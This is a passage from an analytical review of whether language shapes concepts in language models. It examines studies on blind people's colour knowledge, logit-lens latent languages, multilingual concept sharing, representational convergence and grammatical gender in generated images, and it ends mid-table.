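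*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared people's and GPT models' ratings of how strongly words involve each sense. Every model except GPT-3.5 came close to the human ratings, with a cosine distance below 0.1, but all the models differed from people more than people differed from one another.

### What people born blind know about animals

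People born blind also have to learn about colour without seeing it. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals and asked them to sort the animals by shape, skin texture and colour. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe the groups they had made, with higher scores when people used few words and agreed on them.

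| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest feature to describe. They should have done best on it if they had learned what animals look like mainly from descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, compared with 20% of sighted participants. (Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.) Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of inference doesn't help much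 with colour, because animals as different as swans, sheep and polar bears are all white.

However, people may rarely mention a property even when it is easy to describe. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals*, argue that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. Someone writing about a crow has little reason to add that it was black. If that is the explanation, the second premise has some support, because writers leave out what their readers can see for themselves.

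Knowing a fact about colour also differs from using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Similarly, a model might complete "bananas are" with "yellow" but not use colour to judge which fruits are alike.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects are likely to have. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy tale book, than to objects that don't, such as an instruction manual. Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those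 of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for blind people's answers. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people.

One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about the manual included the phrase "most I've seen", which presumably came from sighted writers. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but GPT-4's training included images, so the result is weaker evidence about text alone than results from older models.

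Unlike a text-only model, blind people can touch a dog, hear a crow and move among objects. But they can't use perception to correct what they learn about colour from language, and neither can the model, so for colour the model doesn't depend on language more than a blind person does.

### Robins, penguins and compression

Blind and sighted people agreed more about broad groups of animals than about the animals within a group. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they compared language models with people. They used judgements psychologists collected in the 1970s about 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture.

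For each of more than forty models, the researchers sorted the items' vectors into as many clusters as people had categories, then measured how well the clusters matched the categories. On a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. They did much worse at capturing typicality, such as people's view that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the cosine similarity of each item to its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", was below 0.2.

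Shani and colleagues connect this with compression. They score a set of groups by

complexity + β × distortion

where lower is better, and they set β to 1. Complexity is measured in bits, as for colour vocabularies, and here it is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the mean of its group. The models' clusters scored better than human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are useful for flexible reasoning.

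The comparison favours the models because k-means, the method that produced their clusters, forms groups with little spread around the mean, which is what distortion measures. People did not choose the human categories to minimise that spread. The scores also had no clear relation to the models' performance on a standard test of knowledge.

The finding about typicality is more informative, but it doesn't show a limit of text. Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods that also learn from text alone, matched people's ratings better than most of the newer models did, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. Text therefore contains some information about which birds are typical, even if it is hard to find in a newer model's embeddings. A newer model might also represent typicality in a way that the similarity between two words doesn't capture.

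### Matching things that have no name

Vision-language models take images as well as text. They convert patches of an image into vectors, which a language model processes along with the vectors for words. Such a model should be able to use images to correct information from text, as people can by looking, but it seems to do this much better when there is a word for what the image shows.

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures, marked one point in the first and four in the second, and asked which of the four matched the first point. In photographs, some points were on parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle pedal, and others were on parts without familiar names, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. They also used drawings of common shapes and random squiggles, and faces of celebrities and people who don't exist.

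They tested the models' answers with and without written reasoning. They also bypassed the answer by checking which of the four points had activations most similar to those of the marked point. These are the percentages correct for Qwen3VL-8B, where guessing would give 25%:

| What had to be matched | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Activations at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
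| Parts with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Parts without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The activations usually contained enough information to match the squiggles, but the model often failed to use it. Reasoning in words made this worse, apparently because the model invented descriptions of the squiggles and relied on them. The researchers also read tokens from the middle layers of another model, Gemma3-12B. They found "triangle" and "pointed", then "star", as it processed a drawing of a star, and "legs" as it processed a squiggle.

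The researchers then taught models names for the squiggles. Before learning names, Qwen3VL-2B, a smaller model, matched 29.0% of the squiggles correctly. This rose to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words such as "anchor", 70.2% with people's names, and 62.8% with random strings such as "0QK2Z2". Gemma3-4B also improved with all three kinds of name, but it did best with the random strings.

This is close to a Whorfian test because matching pictures doesn't require words, and the researchers could give a model a name for something it couldn't previously name. They could also look at the model's activations to separate what it represents from what it answers. Names seem mainly to have helped models use distinctions they already represented, much as Korean colour words may help people respond to a difference they can already see. This contradicts linguistic determinism but resembles the weaker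 claim that using words during a task influences how someone does it.

Other explanations are possible. Parts with names tend to be more distinctive and more common in training images, which may be why people named them. The activations were less accurate for unnamed parts, so those parts were probably harder to match anyway. Teaching a model to name squiggles also gives it practice at telling them apart. When the researchers trained Qwen3VL-2B directly on matching, without names, it reached 98.7% on new squiggles and did nearly as well on small mazes, which it had never seen in training. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that names are sufficient for good performance but not necessary, and that relying on them is a shortcut models learn from their usual training.

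The study also doesn't compare languages. A closer counterpart to the Russian blues would apply the two-copy design of Tomasello and colleagues to squiggles. The first copy would learn one name for two kinds of squiggle, while the second would learn a separate name for each. If the second copy then matched squiggles better across the boundary between the two names, the improvement would come from how the names divide the shapes, because both copies would have had names and practice.

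Words can also make a model less likely to report what an image shows. Xie and Alanwar changed the colours of objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and asked six models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or the same question with "object" instead of "banana". When the question named the object, the probability of the colour in the image fell by 0.04 to 0.09. The effect was small, and models still gave the colour in the image 64–79% of the time when the image was clear. In five of the six models, the relative effect grew as the researchers removed colour from the photograph. Similarly, words affect people's memory for colour more when the colour is uncertain.

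### Do models approach one representation of the world?

If text and images are both evidence about the same world, models that learn from either might end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because fewer representations of the world work for many tasks than for a few. The name comes from Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

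"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" takes its main evidence about text from Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and caption pair, it finds the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counts how many pairs appear on both lists. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. This would undermine the argument that models can't learn about the world from text alone, since a model that had learned enough from words would represent the world much as one that had learned from images.

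Huh and colleagues concede in a footnote that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and that such differences may prevent full convergence.

The agreement was also low to begin with. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with one pair of models and found an average overlap of 13.5% among 1,024 image-caption pairs, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. When they searched among 15 million pairs, the overlap fell to 0.8%. With only 1,024 candidates, two models could agree on a poor match because there was nothing better. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models or two language models still agreed much more, with overlaps of 35–62%.

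The overlap between text and images stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words, so a lack of description was only part of the problem. Their results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, support the conclusion less clearly. Text and vision models' agreement about how images within a category relate was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. For relations between categories, the figure was about 84% (0.79 compared with 0.94), so by this measure agreement was not clearly lower on the details than on the broad categories.

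*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that other measures of similarity can give high scores even to unrelated sets of vectors, if the vectors have many dimensions and the sample is small. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, which inflates the score because there are many pairs to compare (384 for models with 12 and 32 layers). Gröger and colleagues shuffled which items belonged together to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance. After they corrected for this, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures of the overall arrangement, but items still tended to have the same neighbours in different models. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods were large enough to reflect only broad categories.

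Some of the similarity between language models may come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612, where 1 is identical). Shared design is a poorer explanation for agreement between text and vision models, which process different inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. They need not be converging to the world as it exists apart from people, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about.

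The evidence for broad agreement is good enough to conclude that a text-only model learns about more than words. Text seems to convey which things are alike much better than it conveys their colour or pose. If a language model groups cars by make and a vision model groups them by pose, they differ because text and photographs contain different information. The same difference could arise whether the captions were in English or Russian.

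## Whether a model has one set of concepts for all languages

Most large language models learn from text in many languages and process all of them with the same weights. A model could still have separate concepts for each language, such as one concept of a flower for English and another for Chinese. It could also have a single concept that belongs to no particular language, or one that is biased towards English because English makes up most of its training text.

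These three pictures predict different things about a model's middle layers:

| Picture | Activations for a sentence and its translation | Words readable from the middle layers when the text is Russian | Effect on Russian output of changing a concept located with English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | No more alike than for unrelated sentences | Russian | None |
| One neutral set | Alike | No language stands out | As strong as with Russian text |
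| One set biased towards English | Alike | English | Stronger than with Russian text |

These possibilities also have different implications for linguistic relativity. If concepts are separate, each language's text could shape its own set. If they are neutral, differences between languages would matter only near the input and the output. If they are biased toward English, English would shape the concepts used for all the other languages. In the extreme case, a model reading Russian would represent *siniy* and *goluboy* as the same "blue" in its middle layers.

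### Reading words from the middle layers

A model normally computes scores for the tokens in its vocabulary only from its final layer's activation. Researchers can instead compute them from an earlier layer's activation, as if the model had stopped there. They call this method the logit lens, because a token's score before softmax is called its logit.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to look for a latent language, the language whose words can be read from a model's middle layers. They studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Each prompt had one obvious next word. For example, one prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", so the next token should be the Chinese word for "flower".

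In the largest version, which has 80 layers, they found three phases:

- **Layers 1–40:** no word stands out, and the probabilities are spread almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens.
- **Layers 41–70:** the English word is the most probable, although neither the question nor the answer is in English.
- **Layers 71–80:** the Chinese word takes over.

When Llama-2 translates a French word into Chinese, its middle layers may represent a concept that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. Wendler and colleagues think this is more likely than the model translating the French word into English and then the English word into Chinese.

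A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose each vector has three numbers. The first is positive for English and negative for Chinese, the second measures how strongly a word is linked to flowers, and the third holds information about context that no output vector uses. The output vector is (1, 2, 0) for "flower" and (−1, 1, 0) for the Chinese word *hua*. "Flower" has the larger second number because it appeared far more often in training.

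A middle-layer activation of (0, 3, 5) is neutral between the two languages, but it gives "flower" a score of 6 and *hua* a score of 3, so the logit lens assigns "flower" a probability of 0.95. If later layers change the first number to −3, the scores swap and *hua* gets 0.95. The lens's top word in the middle layer is therefore English even though the activation contains nothing specifically English. The lens's output also doesn't depend on the third number, which is the largest of the three.

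Llama-2's real activations are much more like this toy than like a plain English word. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the activations line up with the output vectors, on a scale where a typical output vector scores 100%. The activations scored about 20% throughout the English phase and 30% when Chinese replaced English, so the lens missed most of what they contained.

The intermediate step through English was also weaker when the model only had to copy a word. In Chinese, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word. Every Chinese test word was a single token, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones, so some of the apparent preference for English may come from how the tokenizer splits other languages.

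### From single words to sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar applied the logit lens to whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the model's layers before the model wrote the word. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but small grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not.

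English equivalents of words appeared in the middle layers most often in models trained on few languages. For Mandarin, they appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B (whose makers list only English as a training language), 69% in Mixtral-8x22B (five languages), 55% in Llama-3.1-70B (eight) and 41% in Aya-23-35B (23).

Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make key decisions in a space closest to English, and support this by changing the models' activations. To make a model write about love, researchers can subtract its activation for "hate" from its activation for "love" and add the difference, called a steering vector, to its activations while it writes. Steering vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language.

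Steering is better evidence than reading words off the layers, because it changes what the model does. The result fits the view that the model's concepts are biased toward English, but a model trained on more English may instead represent English sentences more accurately, which would produce a cleaner steering vector even for a concept that favors no language. If each language had separate concepts, an English vector should have had no effect on Dutch or Mandarin, so the result counts strongly against that view.

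Schut and colleagues also mixed a model's activations for the same question in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch. The model still tended to answer correctly, and the mixture mainly affected which language it answered in. This suggests that the fact and the language are partly separate in the activation.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) takes its name from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared models with different dominant languages, using 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. They measured the cosine similarity between a model's representations of each sentence and its translation, then subtracted the average similarity of sentences that did not match. Translations were more similar than non-matching sentences, most clearly in the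 middle layers.

This was true of all four models Wu and colleagues tested, but the latent language varied. In Llama-2 and Llama-3, English words dominated the middle layers when the text was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese, Chinese words dominated when the text was English. BLOOM, which learned from a more balanced mixture of languages, had no clear latent language. The tokens closest to its middle activations were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

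BLOOM had no latent language, but its middle layers still represented a sentence and its translation similarly, so a model can have a shared concept space without a latent language. The English bias in other models probably comes from their training text, and sharing concepts doesn't seem to require it.

Wu and colleagues found that the sharing extends beyond languages to arithmetic. Llama-3's activations for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value. The researchers also report that using English to change the shared representations had predictable effects on how models handled other languages and arithmetic.

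### Shared grammar and shared circuits

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extend the claim to grammar, arguing that models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different types of language. This is closer to what interested Whorf than a shared concept of a flower. But if a model represents the past tense in the same way in two languages that both mark it, we still do not know how it represents the past in a language that leaves it unmarked, which is the case linguistic relativity is about.

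In an experiment described by Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude produced the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. Together they activated a feature for largeness, and the model then expressed that concept in the language of the question. Larger models shared more of this circuitry between languages than smaller ones did.

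On this account, a model determines the language of its answer separately from the meaning. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested where in a model each becomes available. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English. They then copied the activation at the end of the prompt from the successful translation into the failing one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied activations from successful translations of other sentences.

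Some of the failing translations were meant to be in a language other than English. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying a layer 16 activation from a translation into English made most of these come out in English. It made no measurable difference whether the activation came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. Using the same sentence began to help only at layer 17.

The same jump in content appeared in a reading test using questions the model had answered correctly in one language but not in another. Copying the activation from the correct answer into the failed attempt gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying one from a different question gave 26%, about the same as guessing. The choice between languages other than English came later, mostly at layers 22 to 24. Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, went through the same stages in the same order,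 though Llama's changes were less abrupt.

The switch to English at layer 16 contained nothing about the particular sentence, so it seems to be a general signal about which language to write. If so, English words in a model's middle layers may partly reflect a default output language rather than the form of its concepts. But Qian and Scherrer changed only the activation at the last position, so the content may have been present earlier at other positions.

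### Three probes, three latent languages

The logit lens is one of several probes, or methods for reading information from activations. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three of them to the same activations, in up to twelve models and 27 languages:

- **The logit lens** compares the activation directly with the output vectors.
- **The tuned lens** first adjusts the activation, using a correction that researchers train to predict the final layer.
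- **A clustering method** learns where each language's activations usually lie and asks which language's region the new activation most resembles.

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the clustering method often gave different results. In the later layers, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two, which favoured the language of the prompt. The difference was especially large in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. During the training of two models whose earlier versions are public, the clustering method and a method based on decoding words rarely identified the same dominant language.

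Each probe has a bias that could explain its result. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may show the output language in place of an English intermediate stage. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The clustering method is trained on activations labelled by input language, so it is good at detecting traces of the input. All three also have to divide their probability among languages, so the closest they could come to showing that an activation belonged to no language would be an even split.

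There is no independent check on which probe is right, so Bayazit and colleagues don't claim that the English latent language is an illusion. Even with the logit lens alone, English was a stronger competitor in Llama-2 than in Aya-23, and weaker still in Apertus, a more multilingual model. The lens therefore detects some real difference between the models.

But that difference need not be in the middle layers. Suppose more balanced training had given "flower" in the toy model an output vector of (1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 2, 0). With the same activation of (0, 3, 5), "flower" and *hua* would tie at a score of 3. The apparent latent language would disappear even though the concept had not changed. The logit lens alone therefore can't distinguish English-biased concepts from neutral concepts in a model with English-biased output vectors. Experiments that change the activations are more informative,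 and so far they provide better evidence that languages share concepts than that those concepts are biased toward English.

### Language in every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) found that it is easy to tell from a model's middle layers which language it is reading. This should be hard if those layers were neutral. They trained a classifier to identify some 200 languages from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. The classifier's F-score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

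Martins and Dunn also took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and calculated the average activation for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. They conclude that language is a major organising factor in every layer, though they accept that the same layers may also contain shared concepts.

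Their results are compatible with fully shared concepts. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for language and one for meaning. The Spanish word for "dog" is (1, 5) and the Portuguese word is (−1, 5). A classifier that uses only the first number will always identify the language, even though the second number is the same for both words. Comparing sentences with an average has the same weakness. Averaging thousands of sentences removes most of what is specific to each and leaves mainly the language, so the test doesn't measure how close a sentence is to its own translation.

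The averages came from parliamentary speeches and may not be a reliable guide to other kinds of text. In a smaller test with short news sentences, 97% of the clearly Portuguese strings were closest to the French average in the last layer.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, tried to measure the two parts separately. The model was NLLB-200, which Meta built to translate between 200 languages. Mathewson took the words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages and split each activation into a sum:

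activation = overall average + concept + language + remainder

The concept part is the same in every language, and the language part is the same for every concept. The remainder is whatever is particular to one concept in one language. Their shares of the total variation were as follows (the remainder is what the other two leave over):

| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
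| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

The language of a text can be easy to detect in a model's representations even when concepts are largely shared across languages. A model that only predicts text might share less than a translation model, whose training rewards it for treating translations alike.

The remainder is the part that matters most for linguistic relativity. If Russian text gave a model a different concept of blue, the difference would be in the remainder, because the language part shifts every Russian word equally. But the remainder also includes the effects of imperfect translations, words with several meanings and awkward tokens, and its total size is not enough to tell how much of it reflects real differences between concepts. Mathewson also analysed Berlin and Kay's eleven basic colours, but that list has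 only one entry for blue, so it cannot include both *siniy* and *goluboy*.

### Sixty-four sentences

A 2026 blog post by dnhkng, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, draws a much stronger conclusion. Its author fed four models 64 sentences, covering eight topics in eight languages, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair at every layer. One sentence was about photosynthesis, for example, and another about making soup. For Qwen3.5-27B, the post gives these averages:

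| Pair of sentences | Number of pairs | Mean similarity | Above the bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 224 | 0.902 | 0.073 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 | 0.062 |
| Different language and content | 1,568 | 0.829 | – |

The averages don't support dnhkng's claims that language identity has "almost vanished" in the middle layers and that thought and language are cleanly separated there. If language identity had vanished, two sentences that share only a language would be no more alike than two that share nothing, so the second row would be close to 0.829. Instead, sharing a language raises similarity by 0.062, which is 85% as much as sharing content does.

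The gap of 0.011 between the first two rows is at most evidence that content mattered slightly more than language. Each row's 224 pairs come from only 64 sentences, each used seven times, so a few unusual sentences could noticeably change a gap this small.

The averages also seem too high for centred vectors, which the post reports using. Centring normally means subtracting the mean of all the vectors from each one. The vectors should then point in many different directions, with an average similarity near zero, but the average over all 2,016 pairs is 0.84. Either the vectors were centred in some other way, or a few extremely long vectors dominated the mean and left the rest pointing the same way.

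The post also includes plots in which the sentences cluster by language in the early layers and by topic in the middle ones. These plots show only the two directions in which the activations vary most. They are reasonable evidence that topic becomes more prominent, but language could still be easy to read from the other directions, as it was in the experiments by Martins and Dunn.

Even a large gap would not have tested Whorf's claim about grammar, because the 64 sentences vary the topic and leave grammar uncontrolled. Hardly anyone doubts that a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis means roughly the same as its Japanese translation. To test the claim, researchers would have to keep the topic fixed and vary an obligatory grammatical feature, such as the marking of formality. The post's author concedes that the question about such features remains open.

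### Models that learned only one language

A model that learns many languages will probably share some concepts between them, because using the same weights for several languages saves space. Finding similar concepts in models that each learned a single language would be more surprising.

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared three language models. All three used BERT, an older transformer design, but one was trained only on English text, one only on Chinese and one only on French. The researchers gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language and matched the three versions sentence by sentence, which produced about 1,650 sentences.

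Vectors from separately trained models can't be compared directly, because each model's axes are arbitrary. Suppose one model has *siniy* at (3, 4) and *goluboy* at (4, 3), and another has them rotated by 90 degrees, with *siniy* at (−4, 3) and *goluboy* at (−3, 4). The two words have a similarity of 0.96 within each model, but the two models' vectors for *siniy* have a similarity of 0. Zada and colleagues therefore used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best lined up two models, and tested it on the other half.

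After rotation, the correlation between models rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last layer. These figures are relative to a baseline from untrained models, so the models' shared design alone doesn't explain them. English and French were generally more similar to each other than either was to Chinese.

The convergence is real but modest, with a correlation of 0.15. The models can still differ considerably, though many of the differences could come from their different training texts or from chance during training. We can't tell how much is due to language without comparing two English models.

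The researchers also used the models' activations to predict brain activity in native speakers who listened to the book in English, Chinese or French. A mapping from activations to brain activity that was fitted to speakers of one language also worked for speakers of the others, though slightly less well. This is good evidence that people also process a story's meaning in similar ways across languages, but the study compared whole sentences and was not designed to detect a small difference in a single concept.

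### Measuring 81 languages with one model

Wang and colleagues used multilingual models to look for differences between languages, comparing 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. For each language, they measured how dissimilar the two concepts in every pair were, such as "water" and "stone", and ranked the pairs. They then compared the rankings between languages on a scale where 0 means that two languages rank all the pairs in the same order and 1 means that the rankings are unrelated.

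The average was 0.910 with mBERT and 0.932 with XLM-R. Taken at face value, these averages would mean that any two languages organise the same basic concepts in almost unrelated ways. That is hard to reconcile with how well people translate, or with the sharing between languages that other researchers have found inside multilingual models.

The method probably exaggerates the differences. Wang and colleagues gave the models single words without context, so the vector for a word with several meanings may have mixed them. They also used the final layer, where activations tend to be more specific to a language than in the middle layers. The models are also much better at some languages than others, and the researchers had to exclude Javanese because more than half of its vectors were identical to one another. Randomly swapping the concept labels always made the languages look less alike, so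 the rankings aren't pure noise, but noise could account for much of the distance from 0.

The main finding, closer agreement on social and cultural meanings, is based on mBERT averages of 0.874 for that group and 0.924 for nature and motion. But the social and cultural group includes numerals, colours and words for time. Number words form a strict sequence in any language with a counting system, so including them may raise the agreement without revealing much about culture.

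In NLLB-200, by contrast, Mathewson found that words for natural phenomena had some of the most similar vectors across languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72, while pronouns and words like "this" averaged 0.45. Mathewson compared the vectors for each concept directly, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the relations between concepts. Since "nature" can rank near the top or at the bottom depending on the model and the measure, neither result is yet a reliable fact about languages.

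Wang and colleagues' finding that related languages differ less may also be unreliable, because they estimated relatedness from how similar basic words sound. Related languages often spell such words alike, and a multilingual model that splits two words into the same tokens will tend to give them similar vectors. The model could therefore represent Dutch and Afrikaans similarly because of their spelling, whether or not their speakers organise concepts in the same way.

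A multilingual model can make languages look more alike than they are, because the languages share its weights and tokens, or less alike, because it has learned some of them poorly. These errors need not cancel out. A better measurement would use several models for each language, each trained separately on translations of the same texts. Researchers could then check whether models trained on different languages differ more than models trained on the same language.

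## Whether the language of a prompt changes a model's judgements

A model can share most of its concepts between languages and still answer a question differently depending on the language. Suppose someone asks a model whether a new employee should correct a manager in a meeting, and it says yes more often in English than in Spanish. At least four things could cause this:

| Cause | How it could produce fewer yeses in Spanish | How to check |
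|---|---|---|
| Grammar or vocabulary | Having to choose between *tú* and *usted* made the model more sensitive to rank | Train models on texts that differ only in this choice |
| Culture of the texts | People who write in Spanish more often advise against it | Compare texts from countries that share a language |
| Amount of training data | The model learned from less Spanish and misses part of the question | Compare languages with similar grammar but different amounts of text |
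| Translation errors | The Spanish verb for "correct" sounds more like "scold" | Use several independent translations |

When a model's judgements differ between languages, the difference is linguistic relativity only if grammar or vocabulary causes it. There are other possible causes. Spanish writers might give more cautious advice, for example, and the model would learn this from their texts. The model might also be less competent in a language with too little training data, or a bad translation might change the question.

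### Causes and effects in Chinese and English

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reason differently about causes in Chinese and English. They wrote 400 short causal chains, called BICAUSE, with matching versions in the two languages. One chain reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model is asked what finally happens if the toaster heats. A reversed version starts with the effect: "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats."

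Most of the analysis concerns Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model that handles both languages well. The researchers measured its attention weights, which determine how much information from each earlier token goes into the current activation. In Chinese, subjects and the words for "once" and "if" received more weight, and the cause received more than its effects. In English, verbs, "then" and "therefore" received more weight, which was spread more evenly between cause and effects. Wang and colleagues relate these patterns to differences between the languages. For example, Chinese speakers often leave out the subject, so a stated subject may be more informative.

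But the model was right about 91% of the time in both languages, so these differences in attention had no visible effect on its conclusions. A gap appeared only with the reversed chains, where accuracy fell slightly in English and much more in Chinese. The researchers conclude that models learn the Chinese habit of putting causes first and apply it too rigidly, and that this holds for other models too. Their accuracy figures for all eight models (in %) don't support that:

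| Model | English, forward | English, reversed | Chinese, forward | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.0 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
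| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 61.8 |

Reversing the order lowered Chinese accuracy in only two models and raised it slightly in the other six. Llama-3.2-3B scored 27.0% on ordinary English chains and 63.8% on reversed ones, so the scores probably depend on more than causal reasoning.

The frequency of the word order is a likely explanation for the two models that did worse. Wang and colleagues think effect-first sentences are rare in Chinese text, though they did not count them. A small model might therefore do worse on such sentences without having a different concept of cause. Chinese grammar also allows both orders, so the order is not an obligatory feature of the language. The wording may be as unusual as the order, because the reversed Chinese closely follows the English "which originates from". A fairer test would use *zhisuoyi … shi yinwei*, a common Chinese pattern that puts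 the effect first.

The attention weights can't establish whether misplaced attention caused the mistakes. They show which positions a layer takes information from, but not what the information is or whether later layers use it. The researchers also averaged the weights over the tokens in each word, so the results depend on how words are split. If a word is one token in Chinese and receives a weight of 0.10, but is two tokens in English that receive 0.10 and 0, the English average is half as large even though the total is the same. To show that attention was the cause, the researchers would need to change the weights and see whether the answers improve.

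When the model answered correctly in both languages, its activations at the end of the chain were similar, especially in the last layers. This fits the evidence for shared concept spaces. But the researchers left out the chains that the model got wrong, so we can't tell whether the similarity is related to correct reasoning.

### Grammatical gender in generated images

Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, looked at a feature that is obligatory in some languages and absent from others. They chose 200 nouns in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype. French *une sentinelle* (a guard) is feminine, for example, while *un commérage* (gossip) is masculine. Three image generators (DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro) drew a person representing each noun, and did the same for its English and Chinese translations. The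 researchers used other models to classify the 28,800 images. Among those that clearly showed a man or a woman, the average share of men was:

| Nouns | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Prompt in the gendered language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, stereotypically female | 22% | 32% | 73% |
| Feminine, stereotypically male | 65% | 80% | 62% |

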